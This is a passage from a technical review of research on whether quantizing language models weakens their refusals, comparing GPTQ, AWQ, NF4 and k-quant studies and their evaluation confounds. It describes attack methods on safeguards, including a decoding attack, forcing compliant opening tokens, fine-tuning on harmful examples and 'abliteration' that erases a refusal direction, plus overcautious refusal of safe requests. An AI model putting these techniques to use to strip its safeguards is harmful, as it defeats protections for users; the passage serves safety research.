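Chen and colleagues used a decoding attack on AWQ but not on the other three methods. The attack changes how the model samples tokens in order to get past its refusals. According to their appendix, they generated 49 replies to each request under different settings, then had GPT-4 score them and select the highest-scoring one as the final output. This gives a model many more chances to comply than a single reply would.

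 This gives a model many more chances to comply than a single reply would.

The attack also works on the 16-bit model. The fair comparison is therefore between the two versions under the same sampling:

| Sampling setting | 16-bit | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% |
| 500 likeliest tokens only | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
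| 200 likeliest tokens only | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Likeliest tokens totalling 95% probability | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Likeliest tokens totalling 70% probability | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

The paper's text compares 42.4% with 29.8%, but those figures come from different settings. In the setting that produced 42.4%, the 16-bit model's compliance rate was 25.1%, so the increase was 17.3 points. Across all six settings, 4-bit AWQ raised compliance by an average of 11.8 points on Llama and 6.2 points on Gemma.

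Even these increases may not come from rounding. An 8-bit grid has steps about 17 times finer than a 4-bit one, so its rounding errors should be far smaller. Yet the 8-bit AWQ copy of Llama complied 10.0 points more often than the original on average, which is most of the increase seen at 4 bits. Some other difference between the runs, such as the software, could have raised both compliance rates.

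In another test in the same paper, 4-bit AWQ scores 17.4%, but the sampling settings aren't given. That is about level with AQLM and LLM-QAT after benign training, and far below QLoRA. AWQ's rank therefore depends on which of its figures is used.

### How much of the rest is training

In the 16-bit control, which involves no rounding, training on ten harmful examples raised Llama's compliance from 0.3% to 50.0%. The 4-bit AQLM copy reached 77.4% with the same ten examples, so quantization, or the way AQLM trains, may have made the model easier to corrupt. With 100 examples the gap almost closed, at 80.3% for the 16-bit model and 81.9% for AQLM. On Gemma, also with 100 examples, the 16-bit model complied more often than the AQLM copy, at 70.0% against 66.0%.

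The columns of the main table aren't directly comparable either. Chen and colleagues tested the models trained on indirectly harmful data with a system prompt to be "absolutely obedient". For the other two columns, they used a prompt to always carry out the user's instructions. They also trained the models for ten passes through the indirectly harmful data, five through the harmful data and one through the benign data.

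The benign column is the most relevant to ordinary users, but it has no trained 16-bit control. The 8-bit copies can partly substitute for one. After benign training, they complied with 17.1% of requests under AQLM, 15.1% under LLM-QAT and 41.7% under QLoRA, all within 2 percentage points of the 4-bit copies. If rounding error had caused most of the increase, using 8 bits should have prevented most of it. Training is the more likely cause, so QLoRA's high figure is weak evidence about how a plain NF4 copy would behave.

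A smaller comparison in the paper covers formats from bitsandbytes that need no calibration text. Before any repair, attack success was 23.9% with NF4 and 35.2% with FP4. Both use four bits and differ mainly in their sixteen quantization levels, so the choice of levels might matter. But attack success was already 19.2% with the 8-bit format, and the accompanying text doesn't specify the model or the sampling settings.

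### Adding refusal to the objective

If training data can change a model's refusals so easily, an objective that accounts for refusal might preserve them. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* without harmful training data, calibrating on 128 samples from WikiText-2, the dataset Kadadekar also used.

Their method learns rotations and scalings of the weights that would cancel out if there were no rounding, much as AWQ's multipliers do. GPTQ then does the rounding. What is new is the quantity that guides the learning. It compares the copy's next-token probabilities with those of two 16-bit models, the chat model and the pretrained model from which developers made it:

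loss = KL(*p*_chat ‖ *p*_copy) − *α* × KL(*p*_base ‖ *p*_copy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term pulls the copy towards the chat model and covers only the chat model's 500 most likely tokens. The second term pushes the copy away from the pretrained model and covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two reference models, since safety training should have had its largest effects there. Wee and colleagues set *α* to 0.75.

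To see what the second term adds, suppose a response can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance. The pretrained model refuses with probability 0.30 and the chat model with probability 0.90. One quantized copy of the chat model errs by 0.08 towards refusal, and another errs by 0.08 towards compliance.

| Version | Probability of refusing | Squared error | KL from the chat model | Full loss |
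|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Copy that refuses more | 0.98 | 0.0128 | 0.084 | −1.52 |
| Copy that refuses less | 0.82 | 0.0128 | 0.025 | −0.46 |

Squared error is the same for the two imperfect copies. KL alone is lower for the copy that refuses less, even though that copy complies almost twice as often as the chat model. Only the full loss is lower for the copy that refuses more.

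However, that copy also scores better than the exact one on the full loss. Wee and colleagues argue that a version of the loss with *α* = 1 and the whole vocabulary is lowest when the copy matches the chat model exactly. The two-opening case contradicts this, since the copy that refuses more would score −2.05 and the exact copy −1.03. The loss can therefore favor a copy that refuses more than the chat model, although the limited set of adjustments restricts how much more. An overcautious copy might do well on harmful prompts but refuse more safe ones, which the study doesn't test.

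### What the new objective changed at four bits

The most useful test compared four objectives within the same framework on Llama-3.1-8B. It quantized the weights and activations of every copy to 4 bits and measured safety by accuracy on SafetyBench.

| Objective | Perplexity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 7.23 | 62.6 |
| Squared error | 8.37 | 57.2 |
| KL, all tokens | 8.28 | 58.0 |
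| KL, 500 likeliest tokens | 8.29 | 57.5 |
| Full loss | 8.41 | 60.1 |

The copy quantized with the full loss recovered about half of the safety score that the squared-error copy had lost, and its perplexity was slightly worse than that of the copies made with the other objectives. All the copies used the same number of bits, so bit width can't explain the difference.

The size of the benefit is less certain, because it depends on settings that the researchers compared on the same benchmark. The score fell from 60.1 to 58.1 when *α* was 0.50 instead of 0.75, which is about the same as with ordinary KL. It fell to 57.4 when the second term used 50 tokens instead of 500. Some of the benefit could therefore come from a lucky combination of settings. The advantage over the best competing method was smaller on the other models, at 0.8 points on Llama-2-7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B.

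SafetyBench is also a poor measure of refusal, since Kharinaev and colleagues' abliterated Llama scored as well on it as the original. Wee and colleagues did measure attack success on AdvBench for Qwen2-7B. Their method does best on both measures, though they show the results only in a chart. This is some evidence that the objective affects refusal, but it comes from one model.

The results don't allow a ranking of the four common formats either. Plain GPTQ scored only 36.6 on Llama-3.1-8B in this study, with a perplexity of 60.8. Rounding the activations to 4 bits, which ordinary GPTQ copies don't do, badly damaged the model.

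### Repairing refusal at the same bit width

Repair experiments give stronger evidence that 4-bit weights can represent a model that refuses. Chen and colleagues gave the same prompts to the original model and its quantized copy, then used a form of preference optimization to train the copy to favor the original's replies over its own. To limit side effects, they changed only the weights with the largest estimated influence on those replies and stored the changes in the copy's low-precision format.

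On a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, changing the top 60% of weights reduced attack success from 42.2% to 1.8%. Changing every weight reduced it to 1.6%, so selecting weights mainly saved computing time. The 4-bit model's score on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality, rose from 6.4 to 7.1, above the original model's 6.65, so the extra training probably did more than reverse the quality loss from rounding.

Their repair for AWQ involves no training and instead keeps the most safety-critical weights at 16 bits. Under the same sampling, ordinary AWQ complied with 42.4% of requests and the repaired copy with 25.0%, almost exactly the 16-bit model's rate. But the repaired copy stores more bits than ordinary AWQ, so this result can't isolate the effect of the objective.

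In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) built the repair into the quantization step. They started with models that had lost refusals through fine-tuning on partly harmful data. For each layer, they used the original chat model to find a boundary between the activations that harmless and harmful prompts produce. Their quantizer aims to keep the layer's outputs unchanged on harmless prompts and to push the activations from harmful prompts further onto the harmful side of the boundary, where the original model tends to refuse.

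This required 150 harmful and 50 harmless calibration samples. A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful score (attack success) of 44.2%, which fell to 13.6% after quantization to 4-bit weights with the extra goal. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 48.3% to 45.4%.

The harmful score also depended on the mix of samples. In the 8-bit version, it was 8.7% when three-quarters of the samples were harmful and 15.8% when half were. When every sample was harmful, the score fell sharply, but only because the model had stopped producing coherent text. These samples don't act like ordinary calibration text, because the harmful prompts are labeled and the quantizer treats them differently.

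Both repairs show that a quantized model's refusal rate can change a lot while its weights stay at 4 bits. They don't show that GPTQ's or AWQ's standard objective caused the original loss of refusals, because the repaired models had mostly lost them through training.

### Opposite rankings of GPTQ and AWQ

Choices made in standard GPTQ and AWQ builds can also change which method looks better. The clearest examples concern general ability. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues tested models with 1 to 405 billion weights and concluded that AWQ usually beats GPTQ. Kurtić and colleagues later found GPTQ ahead on chat and coding tasks, and they blamed the earlier result on poor settings.

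Lee and colleagues' results support the objection about settings in one case, Llama-3.1-8B, for which they made GPTQ copies with two different tools. The table gives the average scores on an older and a newer set of academic tests.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Older tests | Newer tests |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 69.23 | 22.98 |
| GPTQ, made with AutoGPTQ | 67.97 | 21.02 |
| AWQ | 67.42 | 20.92 |
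| GPTQ, made with LLM Compressor | 66.91 | 20.83 |

AWQ falls between the two GPTQ copies on both sets. A researcher who compared AWQ with only the AutoGPTQ copy would have ranked GPTQ first, and one who used only the LLM Compressor copy would have ranked AWQ first. The gaps are small, especially on the newer tests, so chance could also have affected the order.

AWQ had a much larger lead on Llama-3.2-1B, where it averaged 42.1 on the older tests and the copy labelled GPTQ averaged 37.7. But Lee and colleagues made that copy with a third tool, AutoRound, which learns how to round each weight instead of using GPTQ's column-by-column procedure. The result is therefore better evidence about AutoRound than about GPTQ as Frantar and colleagues designed it.

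An average can also hide a large failure in one copy. The AWQ copy of Llama-3.1-405B scored slightly above the original on the older tests. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, it scored 47.5, compared with 76.2 for the original and 72.9 for the GPTQ copy. Refusal rankings based on one build per method could be just as misleading, because the tool, settings and calibration text all affect the quantized weights.

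## Software faults and how refusal is counted

Kadadekar and Kaya each quantized Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ and GPTQ, and their results conflict. Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused 22.7 points less often than the original, and the GPTQ copy 20.9 points less often. Kaya's AWQ copy complied with harmful prompts about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often.

Luck in the rounding probably doesn't explain this. The random errors that Kaya added to the same model never moved compliance by more than 7.3 points. That leaves the way the two researchers made, ran and scored their copies, which differed in at least eight respects:

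| | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 100 from AdvBench and 120 jailbreaks | 400 from WildJailbreak |
| Group size | 128 | 64 |
| Quantizing tool | AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ | mlx-lm |
| Calibration text | Wikipedia articles | mlx-lm's default text |
| Software running the model | Ollama for the original, Transformers for the copies | mlx-lm for both |
| Chat template | The same "prompt templates" in every format | The model's default, with a fixed date |
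| Longest reply | 256 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Outcome counted | Refusals, by keywords and by a judge | Compliance, by a judge |

### Group size, reply length and prompts

Group size is unlikely to matter much. If the weights are normally distributed, groups of 128 have steps about 10% wider than groups of 64. Judging by Kaya's scaled builds of Llama-3.2-3B, rounding errors 10% larger would lower compliance by less than a point.

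The limit on reply length doesn't seem to matter either. Kaya tripled it on 150 of the jailbreak prompts, and the round-to-nearest copy complied 10.7 percentage points less often than the original at both limits.

The prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation, because neither researcher tested the other's set. Kaya's round-to-nearest copy also complied less often on two other sets, by 5.0 points on SORRY-Bench and by 2.0 points on plain harmful requests. But the AWQ and GPTQ copies were tested only on the WildJailbreak prompts.

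The two tests also started from very different refusal rates. The original model complied with 45% of Kaya's prompts, so its refusal rate could rise or fall. In Kadadekar's audit, a judge counted all of the original's replies as refusals, so the judged rate could only fall. Starting at 100% can't alone have caused the loss, though, because the judge also gave every GGUF copy a 100% refusal rate, even at 2 bits.

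### Chat templates

A chat model is designed to receive its prompt inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Developers use these markers when they train the model to refuse. The template can also add text. According to Kaya, Qwen2.5's template inserts a default system prompt, and Llama's inserts the current date. Kaya fixed the date because the same test would otherwise use slightly different prompts on different days.

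Ollama normally applies a model's chat template automatically, while code that uses Transformers usually has to request it. If Kadadekar's code didn't request it, the AWQ and GPTQ copies received the bare request without the template's markers, and a drop in refusals would not be surprising. Banterhearts states that these copies received the same prompt templates as the GGUF ones. This rules out a missing chat template if "prompt templates" means chat templates, but it could also mean the wording of each task.

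Kaya's study shows that changing the software doesn't necessarily change how often a model complies. The 16-bit originals ran in both mlx-lm and llama.cpp, and their compliance rates differed by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. Neither difference is significant. But Kaya sent llama.cpp each prompt as a list of token numbers, with the template already included, and checked that the server had processed the right number of tokens. Both programs therefore received identical input, so the test can't show what happens when a program builds the input differently.

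### Scores that rise after rounding

Some of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies show implausible quality gains, such as the 8-point rise in BERTScore for Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.2-3B also shows implausible gains, but on other measures. The table uses figures from Banterhearts. ROUGE-L measures how much a reply's word sequences overlap with those in a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Software | ROUGE-L | MMLU |
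|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | Ollama | 0.469 | 54.7% |
| Q4_K_M | Ollama | 0.454 | 54.7% |
| AWQ | Transformers | 0.614 | 63.5% |
| GPTQ | Transformers | 0.646 | 53.0% |

Within Ollama, rounding to 4 bits hardly changed either score. Both copies run in Transformers had much higher ROUGE-L scores than the original, and the AWQ copy also answered about 25 more of the 285 MMLU questions correctly. Differences in how the two programs presented the prompts or in their generation settings are a likelier cause than rounding, though this is only an inference. For example, if only one program penalized repeated words, that could change both the overlap with reference answers and the amount of repetition.

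The GPTQ copy of phi-2 usually opens its responses with "answer 1 research and identify", which reads like the continuation of a worksheet. This also suggests that the model may have received a bare request instead of a message in a conversation, although damage from rounding could cause the same opening.

AWQ and GPTQ choose their codes in quite different ways, yet their keyword-counted losses were within 7 points of each other on every model that had both copies except Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is another clue that most of the loss may have come from something the two copies shared. They shared the software and any fault in the template, but also the calibration text and the group size.

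### Builds that fail

A quantizing tool can also produce a faulty copy. Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B failed outright. Its average loss on the original model's own harmless replies was 9.3 natural-log units per token higher than the original's. The typical probability given to each token in those replies was about 72% for the original, less than 0.01% for the GPTQ copy, and about 67% for the AWQ copy.

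Kaya made a second GPTQ copy that kept some layers at 6 bits, and it was just as broken. This suggested that the GPTQ procedure as run on this model caused the fault, rather than a shortage of bits. Kaya excluded the copy from every analysis, which was reasonable but leaves only one GPTQ copy in the study, of Llama-3.2-3B. That copy was sound, and its loss rose by 0.043 units, compared with 0.038 for round-to-nearest.

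Anyone using the failed Qwen copy would notice the problem at once. A partly faulty copy is more dangerous because it can write fluent text and still behave differently from a correctly made one. Kadadekar judged quality from the text the copies generated, and those scores seem to depend on the software. A likelihood test on identical tokens would be a better check for such faults.

The tools are old, and AutoGPTQ's developers have discontinued it. This is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that Kadadekar's quantized copies were faulty. The only documented failure in that audit was AutoAWQ's on phi-2, which produced no copy.

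One of Kaya's checks shows how to tell a fault in the weights from a fault in the software. The MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B invented the user's next message in 10.5% of its replies. Kaya converted its weights to 16-bit format, keeping the rounded values, and ran the result as an ordinary 16-bit model. The fault still appeared in 8.5% of replies, so the rounded weights had caused it, not the code that runs MXFP4.

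### Counting refusals by keyword

Even if two copies run correctly, the method of counting refusals can make them look more or less alike than they are. Banterhearts acknowledges that Kadadekar's keyword program misses hedged refusals and contractions such as "I can't". The program must catch some contractions, though, because it counted 93.6% of the original Llama-3.2-1B's replies as refusals, and that model's replies usually began with "I can't assist with".

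The table compares the keyword program's refusal rates with the judge's, and gives the gap in percentage points.

| Build | Keywords | Judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 16-bit | 93.6% | 100.0% | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 25.5% | 55.7% | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 16-bit | 76.4% | 100.0% | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 53.6% | 77.3% | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 55.5% | 78.2% | 22.7 |
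| phi-2, 16-bit | 58.6% | 70.0% | 11.4 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | 3.2% | 41.9% | 38.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Q8_0 | 23.6% | 91.3% | 67.7 |

The largest gap reported in Kadadekar's paper is 65.5 points, for the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B. The rates in Banterhearts' safety report imply a gap of about 70 points for the same copy.

A large gap between the refusal rates measured by the keyword program and the judge does little harm to a comparison if it is the same before and after quantization. On Llama-3.2-3B the gap was nearly constant, so both methods measured almost the same drop in refusals. On phi-2 it more than tripled, so the GPTQ copy's refusal rate fell 55.5 points by the keyword count but only 28.1 by the judge's.

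The judge may also be wrong about phi-2. Banterhearts attributes the gap to refusals in unusual wording that the keywords missed, but it also says the judge may have counted some garbled 2-bit replies as refusals. If the judge made the same mistake on the GPTQ copy, the copy's true refusal rate would be below 41.9%. Reading a sample of the replies would show whether it did.

The agreement statistics can also mislead. On the AdvBench prompts, the keyword program and the judge agreed on 82.7% of the AWQ copies' replies and 79.0% of the Q8_0 copies', but chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.58 for AWQ and only 0.14 for Q8_0. Banterhearts concludes that AWQ copies give clearer signs of compliance.

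A simpler explanation is that chance agreement is very high when nearly all replies are refusals. Suppose the judge labels 98% of replies as refusals and the keyword program labels 80%. They would agree on about 79% of replies by chance, so an observed agreement of 80% would give a kappa close to zero. The low kappa for Q8_0 therefore doesn't show that keywords work worse on 8-bit copies.

### What scoring can explain on Llama-3.2-3B

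The keyword program counted refusals the same way for every copy of Llama-3.2-3B, but it can miss a refusal whose wording has changed, as it seems to have done on the Q4_K_M copy. The judged comparison on the same model avoids that problem but seems to mix labels from two judges, so a difference in their strictness would look like an effect of quantization.

The whole result could be an artefact only if both weaknesses produced a false loss of about the same size, which is possible but unlikely. The exact size of the loss is much less certain than its existence.

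The results may conflict partly because some replies neither refuse nor comply. A garbled reply usually contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword program counts it as a lost refusal. Kaya's judge labeled incoherent replies separately and didn't count them as compliance. The same damaged copy of a model could therefore look less safe in Kadadekar's study and safer in Kaya's.

This probably explains little of the difference on Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya's GPTQ copy predicted ordinary text about as well as the other 4-bit copies, so incoherence probably didn't cause its lower compliance. About 4% of the four-word sequences in the output of Kadadekar's GPTQ copy were repeats, which is more than in the original's output but far from a collapse into repetition.

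### Labels that change without a trend

Individual labels change so easily that a comparison needs a baseline for instability. Kaya first checked that the software itself was stable by generating 100 replies twice from the same 16-bit weights. Every reply was identical. The next step was to compare each original with its 8-bit copy, in the test that forced the opening words of the reply:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
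|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Labels changed at 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Net change in harmful replies at 8 bits | +0.7 pp | −1.2 pp | −1.2 pp |
| Labels changed at 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Net change in harmful replies at 4 bits | +6.2 pp | 0.0 pp | −1.6 pp |

The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B is the clearest example. The label changed on 104 of the 562 prompts, but 52 changed in each direction, so the refusal rate stayed the same. A researcher who looked only at prompts the original model had refused would have found 52 failures and missed the 52 opposite changes.

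In Kaya's test of Llama, 4-bit quantization added little to the variation that random sampling already caused. When Kaya sampled replies instead of always taking the most likely token, two runs of the same 16-bit model disagreed on 18.9% of the prompts, while a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, however, also gave less consistent labels when it answered the same prompt several times.

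These figures roughly indicate how much chance could have affected Kadadekar's audit. If 18.5% of its 220 prompts changed label at random, the refusal rate would usually move by less than 6 points, and if 40% changed, by less than 9. The losses on Llama-3.2-3B are much larger. Even the three smallest AWQ and GPTQ losses, of 12 to 16 points, exceed this range, although they are below Banterhearts' detection limit. A test on matched pairs of replies could therefore probably confirm that refusals fell in those copies too, but it could not show whether the weights or the software caused the drop.

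Kadadekar has an 8-bit control for the k-quants. In the four models with a 16-bit baseline, judged refusal in the Q8_0 copies differed from that baseline by at most 2.6 points. But these copies ran in Ollama, so they can't show how much refusal would change in Transformers with almost no rounding.

### Replies cut off too early

Kaya was stricter than the judge about replies cut off just as they began to comply. Cut-off replies were common in the forced test, where 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies reached the 128-token limit.

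Across the original and the 4-bit copy, the judge labeled 21.1% of the replies harmful, while human reviewers labeled 38.3% harmful. The judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off replies but only 12.9% of the complete ones. When the judge labeled one of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, the human label usually agreed, and most of the judge's errors were harmful replies it missed.

The token limit doesn't seem to have caused the shift in Qwen2.5-3B. On a subset of 150 prompts, harmful replies rose by 4.0 points with the usual limit and by 6.0 points when the limit was tripled. But the limit helps to explain why the human estimate of the shift was so much larger than the judge's.

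Kaya's results for AWQ and GPTQ on Llama-3.2-3B have no human labels and depend on a judge that was itself a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B. For the round-to-nearest copy, the rate of unsafe replies also fell under a second judge, Llama Guard 3, by 7.2 points compared with 10.3 under the first. Kaya reports no second-judge results for the AWQ and GPTQ copies.

### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison of GPTQ, AWQ, NF4 and k-quant copies could avoid most of these problems with the following controls:

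1. Send the original and every copy exactly the same tokens, including the chat template, and use the same generation settings.
2. Convert each copy's rounded weights back to 16 bits and run all of them in one program, alongside the original.
3. Before counting refusals, measure how probable each copy finds the original's harmless replies, and set failed copies aside.
4. Include an 8-bit copy in the same program to show how much the labels change with very little rounding.
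5. Use one judge for all the replies, with separate labels for refusal, compliance and incoherence, and let replies run long enough to finish.
6. Have people label a sample without knowing which copy wrote each reply, including replies on which the automatic labels agree.
7. Test the net change on matched prompts, and run harmless requests as well.

The second control matters most for separating the effects of the weights from those of the software, and Kaya has shown that it works. A 16-bit model with Llama-3.2-3B's actual rounding error chose the same first token as the 4-bit copy on 199 of 200 prompts and complied almost equally often. The method needs enough prompts, however. On the first 150, the equivalent Qwen2.5-3B model's harmful-reply rate was 0.7 percentage points higher than the original's, while the 4-bit copy's was 4.7 points higher. On all 562, the two increases were within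 1.4 points of each other.

The same procedure could resolve the conflict over Llama-3.2-3B if both researchers' AWQ and GPTQ copies were converted to 16 bits and run, along with the original, on both sets of prompts. If the refusal rate of Kadadekar's copies on the 220 prompts was still about 20 points below the original's, the cause would be in their weights, and the next step would be to vary the tool, the calibration text and the group size. If most of the loss disappeared, the cause would be the software or the chat template.

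## What rounding changes inside the model

If rounding the weights caused the loss of refusals in Kadadekar's audit, it must change something the model computes between reading a request and writing the first word of its reply. Researchers know roughly where in a model to look for such a change. If one quantization method disturbed that part less than another, we would have a reason to expect it to preserve refusal even in untested models.

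### The refusal direction

For each token in a prompt, a chat model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. In Llama-3.2-3B the list has 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 3,072-dimensional space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that a single direction in this space largely controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights.

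They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and averaged the residual stream over each group, just before the reply begins:

*r* = average for harmful instructions − average for harmless instructions

Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate direction, and *r* is the one that best controlled refusal on separate instructions. Erasing the part of the residual stream that lies along *r* made the models comply with harmful requests. Adding *r* during harmless requests made the models refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

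Editing the weights so that no matrix can write along *r* has the same effect as erasing it, and produces an "abliterated" model like the one Kharinaev and colleagues tested. If *r* carries an average share of what each matrix writes, removing it from a model as wide as Llama-3.2-3B changes those matrices by only about 1/√3072, or 1.8% of their size. Rounding to 4 bits changes them by about 9%, but it spreads the change over thousands of directions, so it disturbs the refusal signal only slightly.

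Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. One found families of directions that can each control refusal, and the other separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that their directions differed, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. Testing only one direction could therefore miss damage that rounding does to the others.

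### Dependence on the first few tokens

Refusal also depends heavily on how a reply begins, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). The effect was strong in the 16-bit originals when Kaya forced the first few tokens of a compliant reply. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model then carried out.

| Forced tokens | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
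|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 29.0% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 18.0% | 30.6% | 10.5% |

Two tokens were enough to undo many of Llama's refusals, and six more made little difference.

Llama's shift under 4-bit rounding seems to depend on the same choice of opening. When Kaya made both the original and the 4-bit build begin their replies to the same jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the 10.3-point drop in compliance shrank to 1.3 points, which could be chance. By contrast, Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build complied 2.7 points more often than the original with no forced opening tokens and 6.8 points more often with two, so rounding also affected how it continued a reply.

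### Copies that keep the direction

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recalculated the refusal direction in compressed copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They quantized some copies with AWQ or LLM.int8(), the 8-bit format of bitsandbytes, and pruned others by setting some of the weights to zero. In the quantized copies, the best direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original model, and its cosine similarity with the original direction was between 0.990 and 0.996. In the pruned copies, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

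The paper concludes that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because they keep the original refusal direction. However, its reported attack tests cover only the original models and the pruned copies, so they don't show how often the quantized copies refused. The AWQ copies may not have been 4-bit, because the paper gives a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would mean 8 bits for a 16-bit model.

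Even among the pruned copies, the cosine is a poor guide to behavior. These are the results for Llama-2, with attack success on plain AdvBench requests:

| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Cosine with the original direction | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 16% |
| Pruned with Wanda, ordinary calibration text | 0.539 | 17% |
| Pruned with Wanda, harmful requests and refusals | 0.351 | 17% |
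| Pruned by weight size alone | 0.337 | 60% |

The last two copies have almost the same cosine, but one complied far more often than the other.

Kadadekar looked for the direction in copies that had clearly lost refusals. This follow-up covered 17 copies run in Transformers: the six 16-bit originals and all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. In every quantized build, the direction had a cosine above 0.97 with the one in the original model. That includes the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate had fallen 68 points by the keyword count. The cosine also didn't separate the "hidden danger" builds from the rest.

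A model's behavior can change a lot even when the cosine is high, because the cosine compares only the direction of the difference between two averages. Suppose harmful prompts average 10 along the refusal direction and harmless ones average 2, and the model refuses whenever a prompt scores above 8. If rounding lowers every score by 3, the averages become 7 and −1. The difference is still 8 and points the same way, so the cosine is exactly 1, but the average harmful prompt now scores below 8, so the model would no longer refuse it. Kadadekar suggests measuring the magnitude of the direction next, but in this example the magnitude would also stay the same.

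The null result may also have occurred because rounding did the copies little harm, leaving their internals almost normal. The audit ran the originals in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ builds, so the software or the chat template could have caused much of the loss. The follow-up used the same software for both.

### Movement along the direction

Kaya's test can detect the kind of shift that cosine similarity misses. For each prompt, it measures how far the model's state lies along the original model's refusal direction just before text generation (the projection), then compares each quantized build with the original model. A lower projection should go with more compliance.

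| Model and setting | Build | Change in projection | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | 4-bit | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| | Half the error | −0.36 | +2.7 |
| | Twice the error | −2.16 | +10.7 |
| | Mirror | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| | MXFP4 | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, free opening | 4-bit | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free opening | 4-bit | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| | Mirror | −0.13 | +3.7 |
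| | Twice the error | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced opening | 4-bit | +0.11 | 0.0 |

The first four rows fit the prediction very well. But MXFP4 and one of the builds with random noise lowered Qwen's projection almost as much as the default 4-bit build did, without changing compliance. The default build's projection fell most in the free setting, where Qwen complied no more often than before. In Llama, the doubled error moved the projection in the wrong direction even though it reduced compliance the most.

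Across all the builds Kaya compared, the rank correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen (not significant) and −0.54 for Llama (barely significant). These correlations also don't establish that projection affects compliance.

The mirror build helps explain the weak relationship in Qwen. The projection should have risen by about 0.80 when the error's sign was reversed, but it rose by only 0.13. By a simple calculation, a fall of about 0.34 out of the original 0.80 would happen with either sign. Many kinds of damage may therefore weaken Qwen's refusal signal a little without changing its replies, so a lower projection alone doesn't show that a build refuses less.

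### Kadadekar's other probes

Kadadekar ran three more tests on the same 17 copies. One measured the change in the entropy of the first token, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible openings. This change didn't distinguish the hidden-danger builds from the others (p = 0.61). That is not very surprising, because entropy doesn't depend on which opening is more likely. A model that gives a refusal 90% and compliance 10% has the same entropy as one that gives them 10% and 90%.

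Another test looked for changes in calibration, using summaries of how confident the models were, and found nothing useful either.

The remaining test measured quantization error in "safety-associated" neurons, which Kadadekar defined as the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts in the 16-bit model. In the AWQ and GPTQ builds, these neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, a difference far too large to be chance. If rounding error is largest in the neurons involved in refusal, that could explain why refusal degrades before text quality does.

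But the extra error was about as large in the builds outside the hidden-danger group, so it doesn't predict which builds belong to that group. Kadadekar therefore treats the result as descriptive. The comparison is limited because the refusal rates of the four AWQ and GPTQ builds outside the group had also fallen, by 14 to 48 points. A better test would be whether refusal fell more in builds with more error in these neurons, and it would include k-quants, whose refusal rates fell little.

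The neurons may not be specific to refusal either. A neuron's activation could differ greatly between harmful and harmless prompts just because its weights are large, and large weights tend to have larger rounding errors.

### When a small lead disappears

A different account starts with the competition between possible openings. Arditi and colleagues use a convenient measure of this, the log-odds that the first token begins a refusal:

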